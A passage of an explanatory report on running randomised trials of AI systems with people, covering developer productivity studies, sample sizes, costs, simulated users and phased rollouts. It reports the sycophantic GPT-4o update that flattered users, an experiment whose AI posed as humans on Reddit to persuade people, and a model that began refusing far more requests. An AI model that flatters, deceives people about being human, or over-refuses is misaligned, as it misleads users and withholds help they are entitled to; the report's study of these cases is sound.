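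Programmers reported their own working time, but most also recorded their screens. The researchers checked 54 recordings for cheating and found three in which someone used AI on a task where it was not allowed. They also labelled 143 hours of video in detail. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results.

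Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from the setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and had strict quality standards, and the AI often produced code that needed major changes. The researchers warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming or to later AI tools.

People have continued to report large gains in their own productivity. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent estimated a threefold increase in speed from AI. Tools had improved a great deal by then, so much of this increase may be real. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers had been in 2025.

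### When programmers would not work without AI

METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The table shows how AI changed the time that tasks took.

| Group | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
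|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning programmers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new programmers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero. METR believes AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than these figures suggest, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

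Withholding tasks that AI speeds up hides part of its benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the rest, reducing the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12 with it, so the saving appears to be only 14%. Assigning tasks by coin flip still gives an unbiased estimate of the saving on the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the programmer's work.

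Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This problem is worse because it undermines the random assignment. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the ones they complete will be unusually quick, and AI will look less useful than it is.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

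Time had become harder to measure because some programmers worked on one job while an AI agent did another, and they struggled to say how long either had taken. Others said that AI changed which jobs they took on and how good the finished work was, effects that a trial measuring only speed would miss.

METR is considering several changes, all with drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but would be less realistic than the original trial. Assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

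In a separate analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher treats these as a rough upper limit on the true benefit. One likely reason is that people may give an agent jobs they would never have spent hours on themselves.

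### Giving everyone an AI

As AI use spreads, it will become harder to recruit people for an arm without it and to keep them there. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups' easy access to AI as a problem particular to trials of language models. Hong and colleagues controlled every device in the room, which is not possible when people work on their own computers. It is also becoming less clear what counts as "no AI". Becker and colleagues let programmers in the condition without AI use search engines, which sometimes use AI.

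A design comparison avoids much of this problem because everyone gets an AI. A programmer who would refuse to give up an assistant might accept either of two versions of it, and would have less reason to withhold tasks. Researchers could also randomise the version for each task to get the same precision from a small group. Some participants might still switch to their usual assistant if they disliked the assigned one, so researchers would need to monitor which assistant they used.

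Comparing two versions of an AI usually takes many more participants than comparing either with no AI, because the difference to be detected is smaller. In the political persuasion experiments, talking to a chatbot typically moved opinions by about 9 points compared with the control group, while most design changes altered that effect by less than 3 points. One exception is the Turkish pupils' practice scores, which differed more between the two AI versions (22 points) than between the ordinary chat and no AI (14 points).

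According to the essay for METR, adding another AI model to a laboratory trial is straightforward because most costs are fixed once participants have been recruited. But splitting Hong and colleagues' AI arm between two models would have left only about 38 people per model, in a trial that already had too few successes.

A trial comparing a model with safeguards to one without would face the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that companies use to detect dangerous requests, so their trial did not measure how much such filters would hinder a novice. A filter can probably take away little more than the help the AI would have given. If 153 people were too few to measure that help, they would also be too few to measure how much of it a filter removes.

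## Why trials that vary the design are rare

Many experiments have compared AI designs. Most of the experiments on catching AI errors compared several interfaces, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models in conversations with tens of thousands of people. But these experiments were short, and many measured only people's answers to survey questions. Companies also compare designs routinely, but the public rarely sees the results. OpenAI, for example, often tests many small changes to a model separately, combines them into one update and then tries the update on live users.

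There appear to be few public trials in which people use different versions of a live system for weeks and researchers then measure what they do. The chess trial and the Taipei tutoring trial fit this description, and so does the Turkish one if four class sessions count as extended use. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial for four weeks, but their main behavioural measure was whether people said goodbye to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial relied mainly on questionnaires.

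### Why the interview study cannot provide a count

Measuring how scarce these trials are would require a systematic literature search that counts every qualifying trial. Paskov and colleagues did a small systematic search, but for comparisons of people's performance with and without a language model. They found 106 articles on Google Scholar from January 2023 to June 2025 and kept the 10 that made this comparison. The Turkish trial qualified because one of its arms had no AI, but a trial like Kirk and colleagues', in which everyone had a chatbot, would not have. A full count would take much more work, since a broad search for language models and randomised controlled trials returned close to 4,000 results.

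Their interviews have the same limitation. The researchers, led from RAND, a US research institute, contacted 53 people with experience of human uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials of access. The median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

The figure of 15 out of 16 doesn't show what share of all AI trials test access, because the researchers chose people because they had run access comparisons and then asked them to suggest others.

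The interviews are better evidence of why it is hard to run experiments on people using AI, but they mostly cover universities and independent institutes. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although the researchers tried several times to recruit more.

Seven of the 16 studies assessed whether AI could help someone carry out an attack or other serious misuse, which suggests one reason why access comparisons attract attention. People worried about misuse first want to know whether a model helps at all, and only an access comparison can show that.

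Not every problem the practitioners described applies to design comparisons. For example, when a trial compares people who have an AI with people who don't, participants know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how well they do. In a design comparison, everyone has an AI, and researchers don't have to tell participants which version they are using.

### How many people a comparison needs

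A trial that splits 110 people between two arms has 80% power to detect an effect of about d = 0.53. It has only about an 18% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, roughly the size of the difference in advice-seeking between Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

For a simple comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

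where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.842 from the 80% power. For d = 0.2, this gives about 393 people per arm, or 1,965 for five arms. Kirk and colleagues had between 394 and 402 people at each of their five steering strengths. Because the formula divides by the square of d, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

A trial with five arms also has ten pairs to compare, and a researcher who tests all of them has ten chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold equally among the pairs raises the required sample to about 666 people per arm, or 3,330 in total. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by combining their two warm versions and their two cold ones. With about 800 people in each combined group, that comparison could detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations.

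Developers may also want to know whether a design affects some people more than others, or has a larger effect for some topics. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Suppose researchers divide people equally between a warm and a cold chatbot, and between emotional and political topics. They estimate the overall effect of warmth by comparing the half of the sample that used the warm chatbot with the half that used the cold one. They estimate the interaction by calculating the effect of warmth separately for each topic and subtracting one result from the other.

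Each of these separate estimates uses half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half that size.

Researchers can reduce the required sample size by measuring the outcome before the trial and adjusting for it. If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.7, the adjustment cuts the sample by about half. It helps less with outcomes such as attachment to a new chatbot, because people cannot report attachment to a chatbot they have not yet used.

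### An estimate of participants' pay

Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 1,820 people completed the four-week, 21-session trial. They do not report the total pay. If each session took 12 minutes, enough for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes and some questions, pay before bonuses would be 1,820 × 21 × 0.2 hours × £12, or about £92,000. At 15 minutes a session, it would be about £115,000.

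This estimate leaves out the separate single-session study, as well as bonuses, recruitment fees, computing, staff and payments to people who left early. Staff may well have cost more than participants, because the team had to train and check the steering vector, build the chat system and monitor participants' welfare.

The table applies the same rate, about £50 per person, to other questions a developer might ask. All the figures assume 80% power and no adjustment for starting scores.

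| What the trial should detect | People needed | Estimated pay |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 between two designs | 786 | £40,000 |
| A difference of 0.2 between one chosen pair of five designs | 1,965 | £99,000 |
| A difference of 0.2 between any pair of five designs | 3,330 | £168,000 |
| An interaction of 0.2 | 3,144 | £158,000 |
| An interaction of 0.1 | 12,576 | £634,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford any of these, and the most expensive costs less than the biology trial. A university team might struggle to afford more than the first. Pay is a serious barrier for some researchers, but it does not explain why the companies with the most users publish so few trials.

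### Finding the right participants

These estimates assume that any adult can take part, but many questions concern particular groups. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the attackers they are worried about, so they use students or professionals with different motives.

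Researchers who run trials of chatbot design have a similar difficulty recruiting the users most likely to be harmed. Before Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 4% of participants used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. To recruit 786 such people from a similar population, researchers would have to screen nearly 20,000, even if everyone who qualified agreed to take part.

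How much people gain from an AI system also depends on their experience with AI. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from a model that they could use well after six months of learning about it. A design that suits beginners, such as an assistant that asks many questions, may slow down people who know what they want. Researchers who want results for both groups need to recruit enough of each, so they again face the problem of interactions.

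Participants in online trials may also have an AI complete their surveys. If this happens equally in every arm, it makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose 10% of the answers in each arm come from an AI that knows nothing about the assigned chatbot. A true effect of 0.2 would appear as about 0.18, and the trial would need about 485 people per arm instead of 393. Unequal use would be worse, because it could create a difference between arms that doesn't reflect the design's effect on people. Participants who find their assigned chatbot tedious might be more likely to have another AI complete the whole session.

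### Models that change during a trial

A commercial model can also change while researchers are studying it. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests while their team was still planning its experiment, and the earlier version was no longer available.

If the model changes for everyone at once, as in the biology trial, the comparison between arms remains valid but no longer measures the effect of a single model. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison may be biased. A model change could also narrow or widen the gap between two designs. For example, a prompt that makes one version of a model noticeably warmer may have little effect on a later version that is already warm.

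Such changes can be frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in just under a year. If they had been evenly spaced, a four-week trial starting on a random date would have had about a 40% chance of including one. Researchers might not have known about it, since OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own copy of Llama, which nobody else could change. But they acknowledge that their model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outside researchers often have to choose between a model they can control and one that resembles what most people use.

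### What outsiders cannot vary or publish

Researchers outside a company can rewrite a commercial chatbot's prompt or change its interface, but they usually cannot change how the company trains it. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, could not tell which change in training had made the newer version of GPT-4o more persuasive. To find out, they would have needed models that differ in a single training decision, and only the developer can make those models. A company that tests its changes separately, as OpenAI does, may already have them.

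Working with the company solves this problem but may restrict what researchers can publish. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee said researchers can secure the right to publish in a contract, but whether a company agrees depends partly on how much each side needs the other.

Published results can also leave out details that readers need to judge them and other researchers need to repeat the study. Another interviewee complained that the reports companies release with new models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something in depth.

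### What OpenAI measured before the GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a useful test of these explanations because OpenAI, unlike outsiders, controlled the training and had plenty of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A test on one user in 10,000 would have included 50,000 people, four times as many as the largest trial in the table.

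OpenAI later said that its launch process had no test that measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The user ratings OpenAI collected were likely to favour the update, because the company had used the same kind of rating to train it.

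OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, each looked beneficial alone but may have increased sycophancy when combined. Tests of each change alone would not have detected such an interaction, even with a good measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI later said it was wrong to trust users' ratings over its expert testers' doubts. Its account does not show that commercial pressure caused the mistake, but companies do have an incentive to favour ratings. Ratings arrive quickly, and a version that people like is good for business. Measuring harm to users' judgement takes longer and could produce evidence against the company's own product.

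After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteers can give detailed feedback, but they may be unusually keen on the product and so less likely to notice that it has become too agreeable. OpenAI also promised release notes that explain known limitations, which are useful, but much less so than publishing the tests.

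### Consent and the Reddit experiment

University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval. Kirk and colleagues had their trial reviewed at the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Participants gave informed consent, could press a button to stop a conversation and report harm, and received an explanation of the research at the end.

Designs that researchers expect to be harmful are difficult to test in trials. Stronger evidence that a warm chatbot hurts lonely people, for example, would make it harder to justify assigning lonely people to use one. A company can still release the same chatbot to all its users without approval from a university ethics committee.

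Informed consent also makes a trial less realistic, because people who know they are being studied may behave differently. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an experiment linked to the University of Zurich, gave this as a reason to study people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the experiment used AI to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

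The experiment compared three versions of an AI system on a behavioural outcome, and the researchers randomly assigned each post to one version. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from earlier posts. The third was trained on comments that had previously persuaded people on the forum, where users award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view.

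| Version | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on the forum's comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |

The results are also scientifically weaker than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If one version's comments made people more likely to delete their posts, the groups were no longer comparable. The version trained on forum comments used only GPT-4o, while the others used three different models, so its lower score may not be due to its style. The researchers also compared the AI with human commenters, who earned deltas for about 3% of comments, but did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI.

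The deception caused outrage. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI's invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers said the study would have been unfeasible if they had revealed the use of AI, and was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The forum's moderators replied that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but could not accept people manipulating their members. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said participants must be told about risks even when they are low.

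Ethics review did not prevent the experiment. A university committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish their results, and the university plans stricter reviews.

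Most design comparisons need much less deception than the Reddit study. Researchers can tell participants that they will talk to one of several chatbots, conceal only which trait differs, and reveal it afterwards. The Reddit researchers could not do this because they wanted people to believe they were talking to a human.

Trials with volunteers will leave some questions unanswered, because no volunteer can behave exactly like someone who is unaware of being studied. A company's ordinary users come closer to doing so than paid participants, but companies risk criticism when they experiment on users. In 2014, Facebook faced an outcry for secretly changing thousands of people's news feeds to test the effect on their mood. Reactions like this may discourage companies from publishing experiments more than from running them.

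### How quickly results age

By the time a trial is published, the model it tested may be out of date. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an analysis of which models had led its index, which combines scores from many tests. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

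Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025 and released their paper that December. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the lead would have changed about five times between the first session and the paper's release. The Turkish pupils in Bastani and colleagues' trial used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, when it was still the leading model. It had lost that position more than a year before the journal version appeared.

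Updating a trial for a new model is expensive because it requires new participants, whereas researchers can run a set of test questions on a new model within hours. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described this difficulty when reviewers ask for results with another model. People also become more experienced with AI, so repeating the same trial six months later could give a different result even with the same model.

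But some results can still hold after a new model tops a capability index, because the index measures how well models perform on tests, not how warm or agreeable they are. Results that depend on a model's mistakes probably become outdated fastest. For example, a newer model would make far fewer errors than GPT-4 did on the Turkish practice problems. People's tendency to copy answers, or to trust someone who agrees with them, may change much more slowly.

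Researchers can also connect an older trial to newer systems. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the trait they had varied, which gave a rough idea of where each would fall on their curve. This works only if people respond to the trait the same way when a more capable model displays it, which would need testing.

### When a large trial is not worth its cost

Developers make far too many changes to test each one for a month. Many changes cannot plausibly affect anyone's beliefs or wellbeing, and others are easy to reverse. OpenAI, for example, noticed the problem with its April update within two days of completing the launch and restored the old version in about 24 hours. If a new version is better, delaying it for a trial also leaves people using the worse one in the meantime.

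Testing every feature would also produce many false positives. Suppose a developer tests 100 features, of which five have a real effect of d = 0.2 on users. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, the trials would on average detect four of the five real effects, but would also show an effect by chance for about five of the other 95 features. More than half of the apparent effects would be false, and the developer would need further trials to find out which.

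The case for a trial is stronger when a harm builds up slowly or users can't see it, because being able to reverse a change quickly doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. The Turkish pupils did not realise that the ordinary chat had left them less able to solve problems alone, and a developer watching their ratings would have missed it too. Changing how readily an assistant agrees with people, or whether it gives students the answer, carries this kind of risk.

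Whether a trial is worth its cost also depends on the number of users. A £92,000 trial costs about a fiftieth of a penny per user for a company with 500 million users, but more than £9 per user for a company with 10,000, which could easily exceed the value of its findings. Small developers therefore have good reason to rely on other organisations' trials, but they can only do this if larger companies and public institutes publish theirs.

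## Whether simulated users, short studies or usage records can replace trials

Developers who can't afford a month-long trial can use language models to simulate users, run studies that last a few minutes, or analyse existing users' records. Any of these could replace a trial if it reliably predicted the trial's results.

### Simulated patients and real people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden severe headache. People chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Doctors had supplied the right answers.

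The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Later, they had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations with the same models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
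|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (1.45 to 2.13). These odds imply that the control group named one in just under half of cases. A developer who compared simulated patients with this control group would have concluded that the chatbots helped people identify conditions, when the chatbots made people worse at it.

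The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with people, depending on the model, so many people saw a correct suggestion and left it out of their answer. People also left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people gave only part of the necessary information in their first message.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated and human accuracy were unrelated for naming conditions and weakly related for choosing an action. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, whereas real people varied. Exam questions were no better a guide, as models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of their users identified.

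Bean and colleagues' results are strong evidence against using simple simulations to estimate how well people will do with a chatbot, but weaker evidence about whether simulations can compare designs. People did similarly with all three chatbots, so there was little difference for a simulation to predict. The models date from 2024, and the team added the simulations after pre-registering the trial.

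### Simulated users are too cooperative

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations (*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*). Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, told to act as a human user, wrote 418, and GPT-5.2, playing a more detailed character, wrote 2,102. Simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback than real users, which would make a chatbot look better than it is.

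In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users tended to give all the necessary information at the start and rarely pushed back when the AI agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

The most accurate simulator's results were still fairly close to people's. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with this simulator differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. The simulated users' opinions were less accurate, as GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

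More capable models may not solve these problems, since Zhou and colleagues found that they were not reliably better at imitating users. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study, based on about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, that found that training models to be helpful assistants makes them worse at modelling people.

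In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable evidence for simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine randomly assigned models for mathematics tutoring or writing. They gave simulated users profiles describing real users' knowledge, preferences and writing style. Ratings based on the simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as using people.

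This comes close to testing whether simulated users can compare designs, but the researchers took the profiles from the real users' conversations, which a developer testing a new chatbot would not have. The correlations also covered combinations of model and task type, so they may arise partly because some tasks go badly with any assistant. And the simulation predicted ratings, which in several trials were a poor guide to how well a chatbot served people.

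### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can also ask a language model to predict an experiment's result. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated groups to get predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85 in an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues). The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, although GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. They were less accurate for a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once.

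Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had newer models use researchers' published plans to forecast study results. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations. That is impressive, but an error of that size is about half the difference in advice-seeking between Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

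Astra's forecasts were about as accurate as trials with 138 people per arm. Their mean squared error was 0.0145 after Vivalt removed the part that came from chance variation in the experiments, and a simple two-arm trial with n people per arm has an expected squared error of about 2/n. But by the same calculation, always predicting zero would have been as accurate as trials with 52 people per arm, because most of the real effects were small.

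In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy but had trouble with social norms and ethical dilemmas, which people often discuss with chatbots. Predicting who is affected is also harder. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. Neither study set out to predict the results of AI design trials, and success with other subjects may not carry over.

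Choosing a simulator by how closely its answers match people's can lead to less accurate estimates of treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to the data, but their errors on the messages' effects were about twice as large. The prompt that best reproduced people's answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

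Simulations were least accurate for behaviour. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action among real participants (0.11), but the correlation was much stronger among one model's simulated participants (0.39). A similar simulator might wrongly predict that if a chatbot makes people feel sorry, they will also apologise.

Training on past experiments may help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used data from 210 experiments to bring a model's predictions 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers in new studies. But Li and Ji found that more realistic answers don't guarantee more accurate estimates of effects. Conversely, a simulator that is too polite might still rank two chatbots correctly if it is equally polite to both.

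### When a single session is enough

A single session is enough when the outcome occurs during it. In half an hour, researchers can measure first impressions and see whether people notice a wrong answer or open a source link. But a short study of a warning cannot show whether people will ignore it once they have seen it every day for a month.

Some effects fade, and Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots became less appealing over a month. Other effects, such as attachment or the loss of a skill, take time to appear. Effects on belief in AI consciousness may also be slow to appear, since users of the warm and cold versions differed in this belief in the month-long study but not in the single-session one.

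A short study can also get the direction of an effect wrong by measuring too early. The Turkish pupils' practice scores made the ordinary chatbot look helpful, but the harm appeared only when they had to work without it. Even a much longer study would have missed that harm if it had measured only work done with the chatbot.

Researchers can inexpensively improve a study with a short session by contacting participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and found that a conversation's advantage over a written message had almost vanished after a month. Follow-ups can detect effects that fade, but not effects that build up with use, because participants do not use the chatbot in between.

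Single-session studies are also much cheaper. The participant pay for one 21-session comparison, like Kirk and colleagues', would cover 21 single-session comparisons, each with the same number of people.

### Self-selection and rare harms in usage records

Usage records cover far more people than a trial can, often for much longer, but those people choose how to use the product. In OpenAI's records, people who used voice had more emotional conversations, but the trial that randomly assigned people to use voice did not clearly confirm this link, probably because people who want such conversations tend to choose voice.

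Usage records are much better than trials for finding rare harms. Suppose a chatbot causes a severe reaction in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 people would have an 18% chance of including any such user. If the trial found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, because the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. Records from 10 million users would contain about 1,000 cases, enough for researchers to study what the cases have in common.

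It is hard to tell which cases the chatbot caused. If one person in 1,000 has a similar crisis each month for other reasons, 10,000 of those 10 million users would have one that month.

Usage records would be more useful if developers randomly assigned users to different versions of a system. Suppose a developer assigns a million users to each of two versions and finds 100 severe reactions with one and 150 with the other. The difference of 50 is about three times its standard error (√250, or about 16), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

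Usage records include only harms that people reveal. If one version of a chatbot encourages people to confide in it, its records may show more crises even if no more occur. Someone who stops using the chatbot after a bad experience may leave no record of that experience.

### A phased release as a natural experiment

Companies often release a new version of an AI system to some users before others. A natural experiment uses a difference that arose for other reasons, such as a release schedule, to estimate an effect. Natural experiments and phased rollouts are among the solutions that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews with practitioners.

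In this invented example, a company releases a less agreeable chatbot in Scotland in March and in Wales in June. Each month, it asks a random sample of users whether they talked through their last disagreement with the other person.

| Country | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, new version since March | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Wales, still on the old version | 44% | 47% | 3 points |

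Comparing the two countries in April makes the new version look slightly worse. Comparing Scotland before and after the release suggests a gain of 6 points, but Wales improved by 3 points without the new version. Subtracting the Welsh change from the Scottish one gives an estimated effect of 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Comparing Scotland with Wales assumes that, without the new version, the Scottish figure would have changed by the same amount as the Welsh one. This could be false if something else happened in only one country, such as a school holiday or an advertising campaign, or if the company released the new version first in Scotland because users there were already changing. Surveying millions of people would not solve this problem, because an event in one country can affect all of its users.

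The company can check whether the two figures moved together in the months before March. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though not certain. The company can also check whether the gap between the countries returns to about 4 points after June, as it should if the new version has the same effect in Wales.

A better plan is to choose at random which accounts get the new version first. This makes the release a randomised trial, so the analysis no longer needs the assumption about trends. It adds little cost if the company already planned to stagger the release. The comparison lasts only until everyone has the new version, so the company may need to delay the final stage to detect slow effects. Letting volunteers go first would not work, because they may differ from other users.

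### Dividing the work between methods

A developer with 40 possible system prompts could start with simulated users, mainly to test how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it keeps its intended tone or gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so the developer should make some of them vague, terse or annoyed.

Forecasts can help decide which designs to test on people. Vivalt found that models' forecasts had larger errors when their ranges were wider, so a wide range may indicate a question worth studying. Single-session studies can narrow the list further, for example by ruling out designs that leave people unable to spot errors. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that dropping designs because people rate them lower could remove the best ones.

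The developer still needs to test the remaining designs in a randomised trial to find out whether people become attached to the chatbot, keep their skills or treat others differently. The trial is also needed to measure effects on particular groups, such as lonely people, since language models seem to be poor at predicting how effects differ between groups. After release, usage records can help find harms too rare for the trial to detect.

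Forecasts can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes ways to use a model's predictions to make an experiment more precise without biasing its result. One approach is to predict each participant's answer from information collected before assignment and adjust for the prediction, as researchers do with starting scores. Errors in the predictions then affect both arms equally on average. If the predictions correlate with people's real answers at 0.5, the trial needs about 25% fewer participants.

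Researchers could decide how much more of this work to give to simulations by testing how well simulations predict the results of completed design trials. Kirk and colleagues' results would be a demanding test, because an accurate forecast would have to show the chatbot's appeal peaking at moderate warmth while belief in AI consciousness kept rising. The test would need a model trained before the results became public, since a newer one might reproduce them from its training data.

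## What would make such trials informative for safety

A careful trial can still leave a developer unsure whether to release a system. The results of Hong and colleagues' biology trial, for example, were consistent with anything from a reduction to a doubling in novices' chances of success. To reduce this risk, a developer can write down in advance which results would lead it to release, change or delay a new version, then plan a trial large enough to tell those results apart.

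The decision also determines which question the trial should answer. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that safety studies often fail to separate how well people use an AI system now from how well they would use it a few years after launch, with practice. The practitioner also suggested asking decision-makers before a study how well its tasks represent the real problem, and pre-registering what they expect the results to imply. A company that has done this will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

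### A protocol for two versions of an assistant

In this invented example, a developer wants to replace its assistant with a new version. Users prefer the new version in short tests, but it agrees with them more often, and the developer worries that they will act on mistaken beliefs more often.

| Part of the protocol | Choice |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The current version |
| Participants | 1,400 adult users who agree to take part, half assigned at random to each version |
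| Duration | Four weeks of ordinary use, with a follow-up after three months |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of correct choices in a final set of everyday decisions |
| Harm threshold | A loss of 3 percentage points |
| Subgroup | An extra 1,400 people who use the assistant for emotional support most days |
| Stopping rule | One interim analysis by an independent committee, which also reviews serious incidents |

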